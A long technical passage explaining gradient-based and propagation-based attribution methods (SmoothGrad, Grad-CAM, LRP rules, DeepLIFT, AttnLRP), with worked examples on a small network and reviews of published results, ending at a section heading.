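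Residual connections slow this decay. They add a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the layer whatever the network's input. On their own, they only change the correlation to (3/4)^L. When they are combined with batch normalisation, which rescales the activations within each layer, the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L. For a network with 100 layers, the predicted correlation is indistinguishable from zero without residual connections, about 0.1 with both residual connections and batch normalisation, and about 0.7 if each layer's own contribution is also scaled down to a tenth.

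Balduzzi and colleagues found the same pattern in image networks on real photographs, but again before training, and they expect shattering to decrease as a network learns. They were concerned that shattering makes training difficult, so their results don't show how noisy explanations of a trained network are. Smilkov and colleagues provide some evidence on this noise. They changed a photograph by an amount too small to see and tracked the derivatives for one pixel in a trained classifier. The derivatives fluctuated strongly, although the classifier labelled every version correctly.

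### Averaging over noise

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced, adds random noise to the input n times and averages the resulting gradients:

score of feature i = (1/n) · Σ ∂f/∂x_i (x + noise), with noise drawn from N(0, σ²)

It describes how the output responds to small changes at points near x, not just at x. In the example network, a standard deviation of σ = 1 gives scores of about (1.74, 0.22), because some of the noisy inputs fall where h1 is off. With σ = 0.1, the scores are nearly the same as the plain gradient.

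Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 samples. In 200 random images, they found the smoothed maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. However, they judged this by eye, and a map that looks better isn't necessarily more faithful. They acknowledge that the network may depend on scattered pixels, in which case smoothing would hide that dependence.

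SmoothGrad also doesn't help with saturation unless the added noise is large enough to move samples out of the flat region, and larger noise makes the inputs less realistic. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.6% of the noise that remains in the maps to samples with values outside the valid range.

Integrated Gradients also averages gradients, but along a single line, and its maps can still be noisy. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes how noise can accumulate along the path and mentions Guided Integrated Gradients as one attempt to avoid this. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) averages over baselines drawn from the line and proves that, with uniform sampling, this cuts the variance of the scores to a third. That figure overstates the improvement, because where the gradient is constant apart from noise, the method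 also halves the scores, and halving alone would cut the variance to a quarter. Relative to their size, the scores are then slightly noisier than before.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) gives less weight to irregular gradients on the path. Across eleven image classifiers, its maps were on average about 47 times as stable as those of the next-best method. The two methods were comparable on tests of faithfulness, which check whether the ranking of the pixels reflects the prediction, so greater stability evidently does not guarantee greater faithfulness.

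### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM avoids most of the noise by stopping the backward pass early. It is designed for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly it responds at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last convolutional layer, where the filters respond to complex things such as parts of objects but the grid still shows where they are:

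a_k = average of ∂f/∂A_k(i, j) over all positions (i, j)

map(i, j) = ReLU( Σ a_k · A_k(i, j) )

Here A_k is the k-th feature map, f is the logit of the chosen class, and the sum runs over all feature maps. The method resembles Gradient×Input at a hidden layer, except that it averages the gradient over positions first. The final ReLU removes negative values, which are likely to belong to other classes. The map shows which regions support the class, so in a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" covers only the cat.

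Grad-CAM's maps have low resolution. For VGG16, the map has only 14 × 14 cells, so it can show that the cat mattered but not whether its stripes did. The example network has no feature maps, so Grad-CAM can't score it.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether a box drawn around the highlighted region matched the object. With VGG16, the box or the class was wrong for 56.5% of images, compared with 61.1% for a method based on plain gradients. The classifier's mistakes account for 30.4 percentage points of each figure. Maps score well on this test if they find the object, which makes them useful for locating things. A good score is weaker evidence that a map is faithful, because the classifier may rely on the background.

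### Gradients in current transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represent each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. Attention then mixes information between tokens by multiplying values by weights, both of which depend on the input. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a list of activations from each activation and divides the result by their standard deviation.

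*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) shows that these operations distort Gradient×Input, even when it also includes scores for the biases. If the scores for each of two terms add up to that term's value, the scores for their product add up to twice the product. The scores for layer normalisation add up to almost zero. This happens because the total of Gradient×Input measures how fast the output grows when the whole input is scaled up. Doubling both factors quadruples a product, while doubling the input of layer normalisation leaves its output practically unchanged.

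Mehri and colleagues ran a deletion test on an image transformer, in which a higher score means that removing the top-ranked parts of the image does more damage. Averaged over four datasets, Gradient×Input scored 37.0 and Integrated Gradients 36.6, compared with 26.9 for a random order. The researchers then corrected the imbalance by changing the backward pass, which produces a modified gradient close to the propagation rules for transformers. This raised Gradient×Input only to 38.1, so the imbalance explains little of its weakness on this test. The same correction raised the score of a method that adds up scores from every layer much more, from 48.1 to 62.8.

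The path that Integrated Gradients uses is also harder to justify for text. The usual baseline is an embedding of zeros, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan concede is not a valid input. The points between this baseline and a real token's embedding generally don't correspond to any token either.

Some recent work on language models has returned to plain sensitivity. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) scores each token by the length of the gradient with respect to its embedding. In LLaMA-3.2, a small open model, the logit for "liberal" as the next word was most sensitive to the word "Columbia" earlier in the text, and the logit for "conservative" was most sensitive to "the South".

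Liu and colleagues also measure a token's influence on all the next-word probabilities together. They find the direction in the network's final layer in which a small change would alter the probabilities most, then differentiate the final layer's output along that direction. This still takes only one backward pass. Differentiating the KL divergence, the standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, would not work because it is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is also zero.

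This score and a related one for the model's confidence significantly outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of 12 token-removal tests, which paired six models from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families with two datasets. That is good evidence that the choice of output to differentiate matters. But the scores have no sign and don't add up to the output, so they can't show whether a token raised or lowered a prediction, or by how much.

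A language model generates an answer one token at a time, and each token has its own attribution. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that gradient noise can accumulate over these steps, so a method that works for the next word may be less reliable for a whole paragraph.

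## Passing the output backwards layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes a single backward pass, like a plain gradient, but it passes back shares of the output instead of derivatives. Bach and colleagues introduced the method in 2015. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe a procedure with five steps:

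1. Run the network on the input and store the activation of every neuron.
2. Give the chosen output a relevance equal to its value, usually the logit, and give all other outputs zero.
3. Divide each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions.
4. Add up the shares that each of these lower neurons receives. The total is its relevance.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the relevance reaches the input.

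The chosen output doesn't have to be the predicted class. If a network misclassifies a picture of a rooster, the user can start from the "rooster" logit to see which pixels counted in favour of the correct answer.

LRP is a family of methods because there are several ways to measure the contributions in step 3.

### The basic rule

In a linear layer, with a_j as the activation of lower neuron j, w_jk as its weight into neuron k and b_k as the bias, neuron k computes the sum

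z_k = Σ a_j·w_jk + b_k

A convolutional layer computes the same kind of sum over a small patch of the image, so the same rules apply to it. The simplest rule, LRP-0, treats each product as a contribution:

R_j = Σ_k (a_j·w_jk / z_k) · R_k

Samek and colleagues justify multiplying activation by weight by noting that an active neuron has detected something in the input, and its weight determines how much this affects the next neuron.

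For the example network at (2, 1), where h1 = 1, h2 = 3 and y = 4, the rule works as follows:

- The output's relevance of 4 splits into 1 for h1 and 3 for h2.
- The inputs contribute 2 and −1 to h1, so its relevance of 1 splits into 2 for x1 and −1 for x2.
- The inputs contribute 2 and 1 to h2, so its relevance of 3 splits into 2 for x1 and 1 for x2.
- In total, x1 gets 2 + 2 = 4 and x2 gets −1 + 1 = 0.

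The scores add up to the output because this network has no biases. If h1 had a bias of 1, its activation and relevance would both be 2. That relevance would be split into 2 for x1, −1 for x2 and 1 for the bias. The bias's share never reaches an input, so conservation is only approximate in networks with biases.

### Rules that limit cancelling shares

LRP-0 can produce very large scores when contributions nearly cancel. A neuron with contributions of 100 and −99 has z = 1, so it splits a relevance of 1 into 100 and −99.

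LRP-ε reduces this effect by adding a constant ε to the size of the denominator:

R_j = Σ_k a_j·w_jk / (z_k + ε·sign(z_k)) · R_k

A tiny ε only prevents division by zero, but a larger one also absorbs some of the relevance, particularly at neurons whose contributions are weak or contradictory, so fewer features end up with a noticeable score. With a deliberately large ε of 1, the output neuron of the example network passes on four fifths of its relevance, h2 three quarters and h1 half. The input scores fall to (2, 0.2), so 1.8 of the output's relevance of 4 does not reach the inputs.

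LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive contributions:

R_j = Σ_k a_j·(w_jk + γ·w_jk⁺) / Σ_l a_l·(w_lk + γ·w_lk⁺) · R_k

w⁺ is w if w is positive and zero otherwise, and the sum over l includes the bias. With γ = 0, the rule is LRP-0. With γ = 1, the contributions to h1 become 4 and −1, so its relevance of 1 splits into 4/3 and −1/3. Both contributions to h2 double, so its relevance still splits into 2 and 1. The scores are therefore about (3.33, 0.67).

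As γ grows, LRP-γ approaches the positive-only rule, which ignores negative contributions:

R_j = Σ_k (a_j·w_jk)⁺ / Σ_l (a_l·w_lk)⁺ · R_k

Now all of h1's relevance goes to x1, and the scores are (3, 1). When the output is positive, this rule can't assign a negative score to any feature, so it can't show evidence against a class.

LRP-αβ generalizes the positive-only rule by dividing relevance among positive and negative contributions separately. The positive ones together receive α times the neuron's relevance and the negative ones −β times, with α − β = 1, so setting β to zero gives the positive-only rule. With α = 2 and β = 1, h1 passes on 2 and −1, as it does under LRP-0. A neuron with no negative contributions needs special treatment, because the fraction that divides relevance among them would be 0/0.

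The choice of γ affects the scores as directly as the choice of σ does in LIME. With γ = 0.5, the example network's scores are (3.5, 0.5), which happen to equal its Shapley values, though the rule does not guarantee this for other networks.

### Deriving the rules from Taylor expansions

These rules could look like arbitrary ways to split a number. A framework called deep Taylor decomposition gives most of them a common derivation. It uses the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point x̃:

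f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σ (x_i − x̃_i) · ∂f/∂x_i(x̃)

If f(x̃) is zero, the terms of the sum divide the output among the inputs. Samek and colleagues explain why this works badly for a whole deep network. The output is zero at a great many points, but few of them are close to x and resemble real data, and the gradients are noisy. A single ReLU neuron is much easier to expand because it is exactly linear wherever it is active. The framework therefore expands one neuron at a time:

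1. Approximate the relevance of neuron k by a multiple of its activation, R_k ≈ a_k·c_k, and treat c_k as a constant.
2. Choose a reference point ã for the activations in the layer below, within the region where neuron k is active or on its edge.
3. Give lower neuron j the corresponding term of the expansion, (a_j − ã_j)·w_jk·c_k.

Each rule corresponds to a different reference point. The table shows the points for h1 at (2, 1), where h1 has a relevance of 1. It includes two rules for the first layer of a network, the w²-rule and the zB-rule. The zB-rule needs the lowest and highest possible values of each input, which are 0 and 2 here.

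| Rule for h1 | Reference point | Distance from (2, 1) | Share of x1 | Share of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 2.24 | 2 | −1 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | (1, 0.5) | 1.12 | 1 | −0.5 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (0.67, 0.67) | 1.37 | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| Positive-only | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| zB-rule | (1.33, 1.33) | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| w²-rule | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The reference points for all the rules except LRP-ε lie on the line x1 = x2, where h1 reaches zero. At the reference point for LRP-ε, h1 is still 0.5, which is the relevance the rule absorbs. LRP-0 has the most distant reference point, and Samek and colleagues suggest that this brings irrelevant factors into the explanation and makes it noisy.

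The weak point of the derivation is that it treats c_k as a constant. c_k is exactly 1 at the output, but in lower layers it depends on the activations. Samek and colleagues argue that two nested sums dilute this dependence, which is plausible for wide layers, but they don't prove it. They also say that the rules "no longer appear to be heuristically defined", which is only partly true because someone still has to choose the reference point. For LRP-αβ, the derivation works only in the positive-only case.

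### Different rules at different depths

Because the layers of a deep network differ so much, users usually combine several rules in what they call a composite. For convolutional image classifiers, Samek and colleagues recommend roughly this arrangement, from the output down:

- LRP-ε for the fully connected layers near the output, with LRP-0 as an option for the very last ones.
- LRP-γ or the positive-only rule for the convolutional layers.
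- The zB-rule for the first layer if the inputs are pixels, or the w²-rule if they can be any real number.

In the upper layers, the function from a layer to the output is simple enough for a rule that follows it closely. Lower down, many stacked convolutional layers make this function highly nonlinear, so rules that favour positive contributions give less noisy results. The first layer needs its own rule because its inputs, unlike ReLU activations, can be negative or have fixed upper limits.

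The zB-rule replaces the contribution x_i·w_ik with

x_i·w_ik − l_i·w_ik⁺ − h_i·w_ik⁻

where l_i and h_i are the lowest and highest possible values of the input and w⁻ is the negative part of the weight. With this rule, a black pixel can receive a non-zero score. If its weight into a neuron is negative, any brighter value would have lowered the neuron's activation, so the pixel gets credit for being dark. The w²-rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores the input values in that layer.

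Other parts of a convolutional network are easier to handle. Max-pooling keeps only the largest activation in a patch, so all the relevance can go to that activation. Average pooling is a linear layer with equal positive weights. Users typically merge batch normalisation into the neighbouring linear or convolutional layer before running LRP. Attention and layer normalisation in transformers need their own rules.

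Samek and colleagues illustrate a composite with the rooster image, using LRP-ε for the last two layers, which are fully connected, and the positive-only rule for the convolutional layers. The highest scores fall on the rooster's head and comb.

At first, users chose which rule to use at each layer by how the heatmaps looked. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) were the first to measure the effect of varying the rule by layer. In object detection, they found that layer-dependent rules represented the model's reasoning better, located objects better and distinguished classes more clearly.

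In the example network, both contributions to the output neuron are positive, so LRP-0, LRP-γ and the positive-only rule all split its relevance into 1 and 3.

### DeepLIFT and saturated neurons

None of these LRP rules for activations can pass relevance through an inactive neuron, even if it mattered that the neuron switched off. A second small function shows the problem:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

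For non-negative inputs, y rises from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 when x1 + x2 reaches 1, and stays there. At (1, 1), either input alone would be enough to keep the output at its maximum. Three methods give both inputs a score of zero, each for its own reason:

- The gradient is zero because the output is flat around (1, 1).
- Leave-one-out gives zero because the remaining input keeps the output at 1.
- LRP-0 gives zero because the hidden neuron is inactive. The output's value comes entirely from its bias of 1, which keeps all the relevance.

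LRP-γ and the positive-only rule also give zero, since an inactive neuron contributes nothing for them to reweight.

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced in 2017, solves this by propagating changes from a baseline. It runs the network on both the input and the baseline, and starts with the difference between the two outputs. Its basic rule, called Rescale, has the same form as LRP-0:

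R_j = Σ_k (a_j·w_jk − ā_j·w_jk) / (z_k − z̄_k) · R_k

A bar marks values at the baseline. Biases cancel out in the denominator, so they don't take a share. With a baseline of (0, 0), the calculation for the saturated example is:

- The output changes from 0 to 1, so it starts with a relevance of 1.
- The hidden neuron's activation changes from 1 to 0. This is the only cause of the change in output, so the hidden neuron receives the full relevance of 1.
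- The hidden neuron's sum, 1 − x1 − x2, falls from 1 to −1. Each input accounts for half of this fall and gets a score of 0.5.

Integrated Gradients gives the same scores because the gradient is (1, 1) for the first half of the path and zero for the rest.

In the original example network, DeepLIFT also matches Integrated Gradients. Both give attributions of (4, 0) from a baseline of zero and about (2.67, −0.67) from a baseline of (0, 2).

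### The example network under all three families

The table collects the scores for the original example network at (2, 1), with a baseline of zero where the method needs one.

| Family | Method | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-based | Leave-one-out | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Prediction-based | LIME, weight halved per removed feature | 3.33 | 0.33 | 3.67 |
| Prediction-based | Shapley values | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
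| Gradient-based | Gradient | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient-based | SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | 1.74 | 0.22 | 1.96 |
| Gradient-based | Gradient×Input | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Gradient-based | Integrated Gradients | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Propagation-based | LRP-0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Propagation-based | LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Propagation-based | LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 4 |
| Propagation-based | Positive-only rule | 3 | 1 | 4 |
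| Propagation-based | DeepLIFT | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The gradient and SmoothGrad scores are sensitivities, so their sums have no particular meaning.

All the methods rank x1 above x2, but they differ on whether x2 contributed. LRP-0 gives x2 a score of zero because its effects on h1 and h2 cancel out. The positive-only rule gives x2 a score of 1 because it counts the increase in h2 and ignores the decrease in h1. That score shows that a hidden neuron depended on x2, but it is misleading as a prediction of the effect of removing x2, which leaves the output at 4.

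The LRP-γ score of 0.67 is the hardest to interpret because it lies between the net effect of 0 and the positive effect of 1, at a point that depends only on γ. Users can defend such a score if it leads to more reliable explanations in large networks, but they can't check it with a single experiment on this network.

### LRP as a modified gradient

LRP-0, DeepLIFT and Gradient×Input all give (4, 0) from a baseline of zero, and this is no coincidence. Writing the relevance of every neuron as its activation times a factor, R_k = a_k·c_k, turns the LRP-0 rule into

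R_j = a_j · Σ_k w_jk · (a_k / z_k) · c_k

The factor for neuron j is therefore c_j = Σ_k w_jk·(a_k/z_k)·c_k. The chain rule for derivatives has the same form, with the slope f′(z_k) of the nonlinearity f in place of the ratio a_k/z_k.

This is the modified derivative that Ancona and colleagues found in LRP-ε when ε is negligibly small. DeepLIFT has a similar one:

| Method | Factor at each nonlinearity | Final multiplication |
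|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | f′(z) | x |
| LRP-0, or LRP-ε with tiny ε | f(z) / z | x |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄) | x − x̄ |

For ReLU, the ratio f(z)/z is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive, which equals the slope of ReLU in both cases. LRP-0 is therefore identical to Gradient×Input in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, with or without biases. The equality no longer holds when ε is large enough to absorb relevance, which is why ε = 1 gave (2, 0.2).

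With other nonlinearities, the ratio and the slope can differ a lot. Tanh levels off for large inputs, so at z = 2 its slope is only 0.07, while the ratio is 0.48. LRP-0 therefore passes back much more relevance than a gradient would. The sigmoid equals 0.5 at zero, so its ratio becomes very large near zero. At z = 0.01, the ratio is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues tested LRP-ε on digit classifiers and found that it failed with sigmoid and with softplus, which is also nonzero at zero, because it concentrated the scores on a few pixels.

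They also show that LRP-ε equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and its nonlinearities are zero at zero. DeepLIFT is closely related to Integrated Gradients. DeepLIFT's factor is the average slope of the nonlinearity between z̄ and z, while Integrated Gradients averages the gradient of the whole network. With one hidden layer and a linear output, the two methods agree exactly, because each neuron's sum changes linearly from its baseline value to its actual value.

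In deeper networks, DeepLIFT only approximates Integrated Gradients, because the average of a product of slopes generally differs from the product of their averages. Ancona and colleagues found that the approximation was good on most of their image and text tasks but failed on a recurrent network that multiplies activations together. Their simple example is the function ReLU(x1 − 1)·ReLU(x2), which outputs 1 at (2, 1). If the product keeps its ordinary derivative, DeepLIFT gives each input a score of 1, for a total of 2. Integrated Gradients gives 0.75 and 0.25, which sum to the output.

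These results also make the methods easier to implement, because software that computes gradients automatically can compute LRP-ε or DeepLIFT once the user replaces the slope of each nonlinearity.

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation change the backward pass at ReLUs too. An ordinary gradient stops at neurons that were inactive in the forward pass. Deconvolution ignores whether a neuron was active and blocks negative backward signals instead. Guided backpropagation blocks negative signals and any signal at an inactive neuron. Samek and Müller point out that these methods identify input patterns related to an output but do not measure how much each feature contributed to it. The maps can still be useful for seeing what a neuron responds to.

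### Shattered gradients

In a ReLU network, LRP-0 scores are identical to Gradient×Input scores, so they are exactly as noisy. This contradicts Samek and Müller's claim that LRP avoids shattered gradients and sudden jumps in the explanation because it "does not rely on gradients". Samek and colleagues correct the claim in their later chapter, where they warn that LRP-0 is vulnerable to shattered gradients in deep networks.

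The claim is more convincing for other rules, as the example network shows at two almost identical inputs on either side of the point where h1 switches off. The output is 4.00 at (2, 1.99) and 4.01 at (2, 2.01).

| Rule | Scores at (2, 1.99) | Scores at (2, 2.01) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (4, 0) | (2, 2.01) |
| LRP-γ, γ = 0.01 | (2.67, 1.33) | (2, 2.01) |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (2.02, 1.98) | (2, 2.01) |
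| Positive-only | (2.01, 1.99) | (2, 2.01) |

At (2, 1.99), h1 and its relevance are both 0.01. LRP-0 splits this relevance into shares of 2 and −1.99, which both vanish when h1 switches off. The positive-only rule passes on no more than the 0.01 that h1 received, so the shares barely change when h1 switches off. LRP-γ behaves similarly if γ is large enough, but a small γ still leaves a steep change. Both rules reduce the change by departing from the gradient, though by different amounts.

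*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) shows that if the starting relevance is 1, every score under the positive-only rule lies between 0 and 1, regardless of the network's weights. The paper's limit for gradients grows with the size of the weights in every layer. For LRP-αβ with β above zero, the limit also doesn't depend on the weights, but it grows too fast with depth to be of much practical use. With β = 1 and ten layers, it allows a range of 786,432.

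To measure stability, they altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs with random noise or changes in colour and brightness. For each photograph, they averaged the attributions of 25, 50 or 100 altered copies, then compared this average with one from a separate set of copies. They scaled all the averages to the same length so the methods could be compared. On two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-V2-S, the typical difference between averages was 2.1 to 4.9 times as large for the gradient as for the positive-only rule. For LRP-αβ with β = 1, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.9, so this rule was sometimes slightly less stable than the gradient.

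This is good evidence that the positive-only rule is less noisy than a gradient in trained networks. However, Binder and colleagues squared the gradients, which makes the largest values dominate and may exaggerate the difference. Without the scaling, they report ratios in the hundreds or thousands, but these are hard to interpret because the methods' scores differ greatly in size.

### Choosing the rules and their parameters

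A user who departs from the gradient has to decide how far to go. In earlier work, researchers tried a fixed list of settings for a single rule and kept the best one. Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025), in *EVO-LRP*, instead searched for a separate parameter value for each layer of the image classifier VGG16. They used an evolution strategy, an algorithm that draws many candidate settings at random, scores them, and draws the next batch closer to the best ones. They tuned the settings on 64 ImageNet images, using three measures:

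- Faithfulness: how closely the scores of hidden features correlate with the change in the output.
- Sparseness: how strongly the scores concentrate on a few features.
- Sensitivity: how much the scores change when the input changes slightly.

The tuned LRP-αβ rule had an average sensitivity of 0.27, compared with 1.16 for LRP-0 and 0.42 for Grad-CAM, where lower is better. Its sparseness was 0.67, compared with 0.49 for LRP-0. Tuned LRP-ε produced even sparser maps, at 0.72, but its faithfulness was 0.058, lower than LRP-0's 0.086.

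The faithfulness results are unreliable. Zhang and colleagues define the measure as the absolute value of a correlation, which can't exceed 1, but they report 1.46 for tuned LRP-αβ and 2.24 for LIME. The LIME score also contradicts their statement that tuned LRP-αβ beat the other methods on all measures. Taking the absolute value also means that an explanation with every sign reversed would score as well as the original.

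Even with a sound measure, the comparison would favour the tuned rules, because the other methods weren't tuned for it. The choice of measure also changes the explanation. Maps tuned for faithfulness or sensitivity covered broad regions, while maps tuned for sparseness traced the edges of objects. Anyone using an automatic search should therefore test the result on a measure that the search didn't optimise.

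Binder and colleagues, who presented their paper at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2026, give a theoretical reason to avoid a small γ. If a neuron's negative contributions outweigh its positive ones, the denominator of LRP-γ can come close to zero, which again produces huge scores. In an ordinary ReLU layer, such a neuron would be inactive and pass on nothing. The problem can still arise when the rule leaves out a bias that keeps the neuron active, or when the activation function lets negative values through. They prove limits on the scores that hold if the negative contributions to each neuron add up to less than √γ times the positive ones. With γ = 100, the negative contributions can be up to ten times as large as the positive ones, and with γ = 1,000 about 32 times. Binder and colleagues didn't check whether their networks met this condition.

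The supplement to *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* reports deletion tests on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50, EfficientNet-V2-S and the image transformer SwinV2-Tiny. Faithfulness got worse when γ was too low or β too high. The supplement describes γ = 10 as too low and γ = 1,000 as appropriate in an example with SwinV2-Tiny, and also shows a map from a variant that tunes γ automatically.

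A γ of 1,000 gives almost the same result as the positive-only rule. In the example network, x2 would score 0.9995 instead of 1. Choosing a rule for its stability therefore tends to mean discarding nearly all negative evidence, and with it some of the information that distinguishes one class from another.

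## Propagation rules for transformers

Four operations in a transformer need their own propagation rules. Attention computes three lists of numbers from each token: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it multiplies that token's query by every token's key, which gives one score z_i per token. Softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_k), and the output is the weighted sum of the values, y = Σ p_i·v_i. Layer normalisation centres and rescales a list of activations, while its variant RMSNorm skips the centring and divides by the root mean square. Gated layers multiply one activation by another, so the second controls how much of the first gets through.

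### Why the rules for linear layers are not enough

In a linear layer, the weights are the same for every input, so all the credit for a product of weight and activation can go to the activation. In attention, both the attention weight p_i and the value v_i depend on the input. The linear rules give the contribution of p_i·v_i to the output, but they don't determine whether the credit belongs to the value or to the query and key that produced the weight.

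Gradient×Input gives full credit to both, hence the double counting described earlier. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, show that the scores going into an attention output y then add up to the relevance of y plus an error term:

2 · Cov(z, v) · ∂f/∂y

Here the covariance is between the tokens' matching scores and their values, with each token weighted by p. The error disappears only if the scores and values are uncorrelated, which is unlikely because the network computes both from the same tokens.

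In layer normalisation, where the scores nearly vanish, Gradient×Input passes on only this fraction of the relevance:

1 − Var / (Var + ε)

where Var is the variance of the activations and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, one millionth gets through. When Ali and colleagues compared the sum of the Gradient×Input scores with the output of a transformer that classified handwritten digits, the two were almost anticorrelated.

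### Holding weights and denominators constant

Ali and colleagues solve both problems by treating the troublesome quantity as a constant. Once the attention weights are constants, attention is a linear layer and the basic rule applies:

R(v_i) = Σ_y (p_i·v_i / Σ_k p_k·v_k) · R(y)

The outer sum runs over all the outputs that use the value v_i. Queries and keys receive nothing. In layer normalisation, the standard deviation becomes a constant, and only the subtraction of the mean remains:

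R(x_i) = Σ_j x_i·(δ_ij − 1/N) / Σ_k x_k·(δ_kj − 1/N) · R(y_j)

N is the number of activations, and δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. For the activations (3, 1), the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 1 and the output is (1, −1). If the first output has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the inputs get 1.5 and −0.5, whereas Gradient×Input would give them values close to zero.

Later papers call this method CP-LRP, for "conservative propagation". Ali and colleagues tested it on nine datasets of text, digits and molecules. They started with an empty input, restored its parts in order of relevance, and averaged the probability of the correct class across these steps. On SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, Gradient×Input scored 0.847. The attention rule alone raised this to 0.855, the normalisation rule alone to 0.907, and both together to 0.908.

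The normalisation rule helped more than the attention rule on all nine datasets, and on two of them the attention rule alone made the result slightly worse. Vanishing relevance was evidently the bigger problem in these models. The benefit may not extend to every transformer, since Mehri and colleagues found that a similar correction barely improved Gradient×Input on image transformers.

Ali and colleagues also used the method to look for bias in DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify film reviews. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. Common Western male names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed the prediction most strongly towards positive, while "saddam hussein", "castro" and "chan" pushed it towards negative.

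### Giving the attention weights a share

CP-LRP can show which values an attention layer used, but not why the layer attended to them. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) therefore sends part of the relevance through the attention weights to the queries and keys, which requires one propagation rule for products and another for softmax.

The product rule gives each of two factors half of the relevance, or 1/N each if there are N factors. These are also the Shapley values of a product with a baseline of zero, since the product is zero until the last factor arrives. In attention, the network first adds up the products of weights and values, so relevance goes to each product in proportion to its size and then splits in half:

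R(p_i) = Σ_m p_i·v_im / (2·y_m + ε) · R(y_m)

Here m runs over the components of the value. The values receive the other half.

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that both treatments of products have precedents in work on recurrent networks. CP-LRP corresponds to a "signal-take-all" rule, in which the gating factor receives no relevance.

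For softmax, Achtibat and colleagues use a first-order Taylor expansion at the current scores:

R(z_i) = z_i · (R(p_i) − p_i · Σ_k R(p_k))

A positive matching score gets positive relevance if its attention weight received more than a proportional share of the total relevance. Some of the relevance does not reach the scores. Achtibat and colleagues assign it to a hidden bias, because softmax outputs 1/N for each of N tokens even when all the scores are zero.

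Earlier versions of LRP for transformers tried to pass on all the relevance. This can assign relevance to a matching score of zero, and the next step divides by that zero. On a question about a Wikipedia article on Mount Everest, two such versions produced relevances as large as 10¹⁵, and their heatmaps looked like random noise. The scores of CP-LRP and AttnLRP stayed between −4 and 4. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) avoided the division by zero because it used LRP to score attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, and stopped the backward pass there, before the input.

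Under the Taylor rule, the scores receive no relevance when one weight is close to 1 and has all the relevance, because the two terms in the bracket cancel. This does little damage inside attention, where half of the relevance still goes to the values. At a classifier's final softmax, however, it could stop the propagation, so Achtibat and colleagues start from the logit. To explain the probability instead, they suggest flattening the softmax, but they didn't test this.

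### Activation functions, normalisation and gates

An activation function such as GELU or SiLU, the smooth relatives of ReLU common in transformers, has one input and one output. AttnLRP passes the relevance through unchanged, which is called the identity rule:

R(z) = R(g(z))

As in LRP-0, this rule replaces the slope of the activation function g with the ratio g(z)/z. For GELU and SiLU, this ratio is always between 0 and 1, so it can't become very large when z is near zero, as it does for a sigmoid.

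AttnLRP also uses the identity rule for the division in layer normalisation and RMSNorm, and LRP-ε for the subtraction of the mean. The result is nearly the same as in CP-LRP. The main support for the identity rule is that it performed well in tests. Achtibat and colleagues' derivation of it from a Taylor expansion at zero adds little support, because the slope at zero is 1,000 with ε = 10⁻⁶, while the actual ratio of output to input is about 1 for activations with a variance of 1. The derivation works only because it leaves out or redistributes the resulting error.

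Gates follow the half rule. In the gated layers of the LLaMA models, one linear function of the input goes through SiLU, and the result is multiplied by a second linear function. Each factor gets half of the product's relevance, and the identity rule carries the first factor's half back through SiLU.

### The rules as an ordinary backward pass

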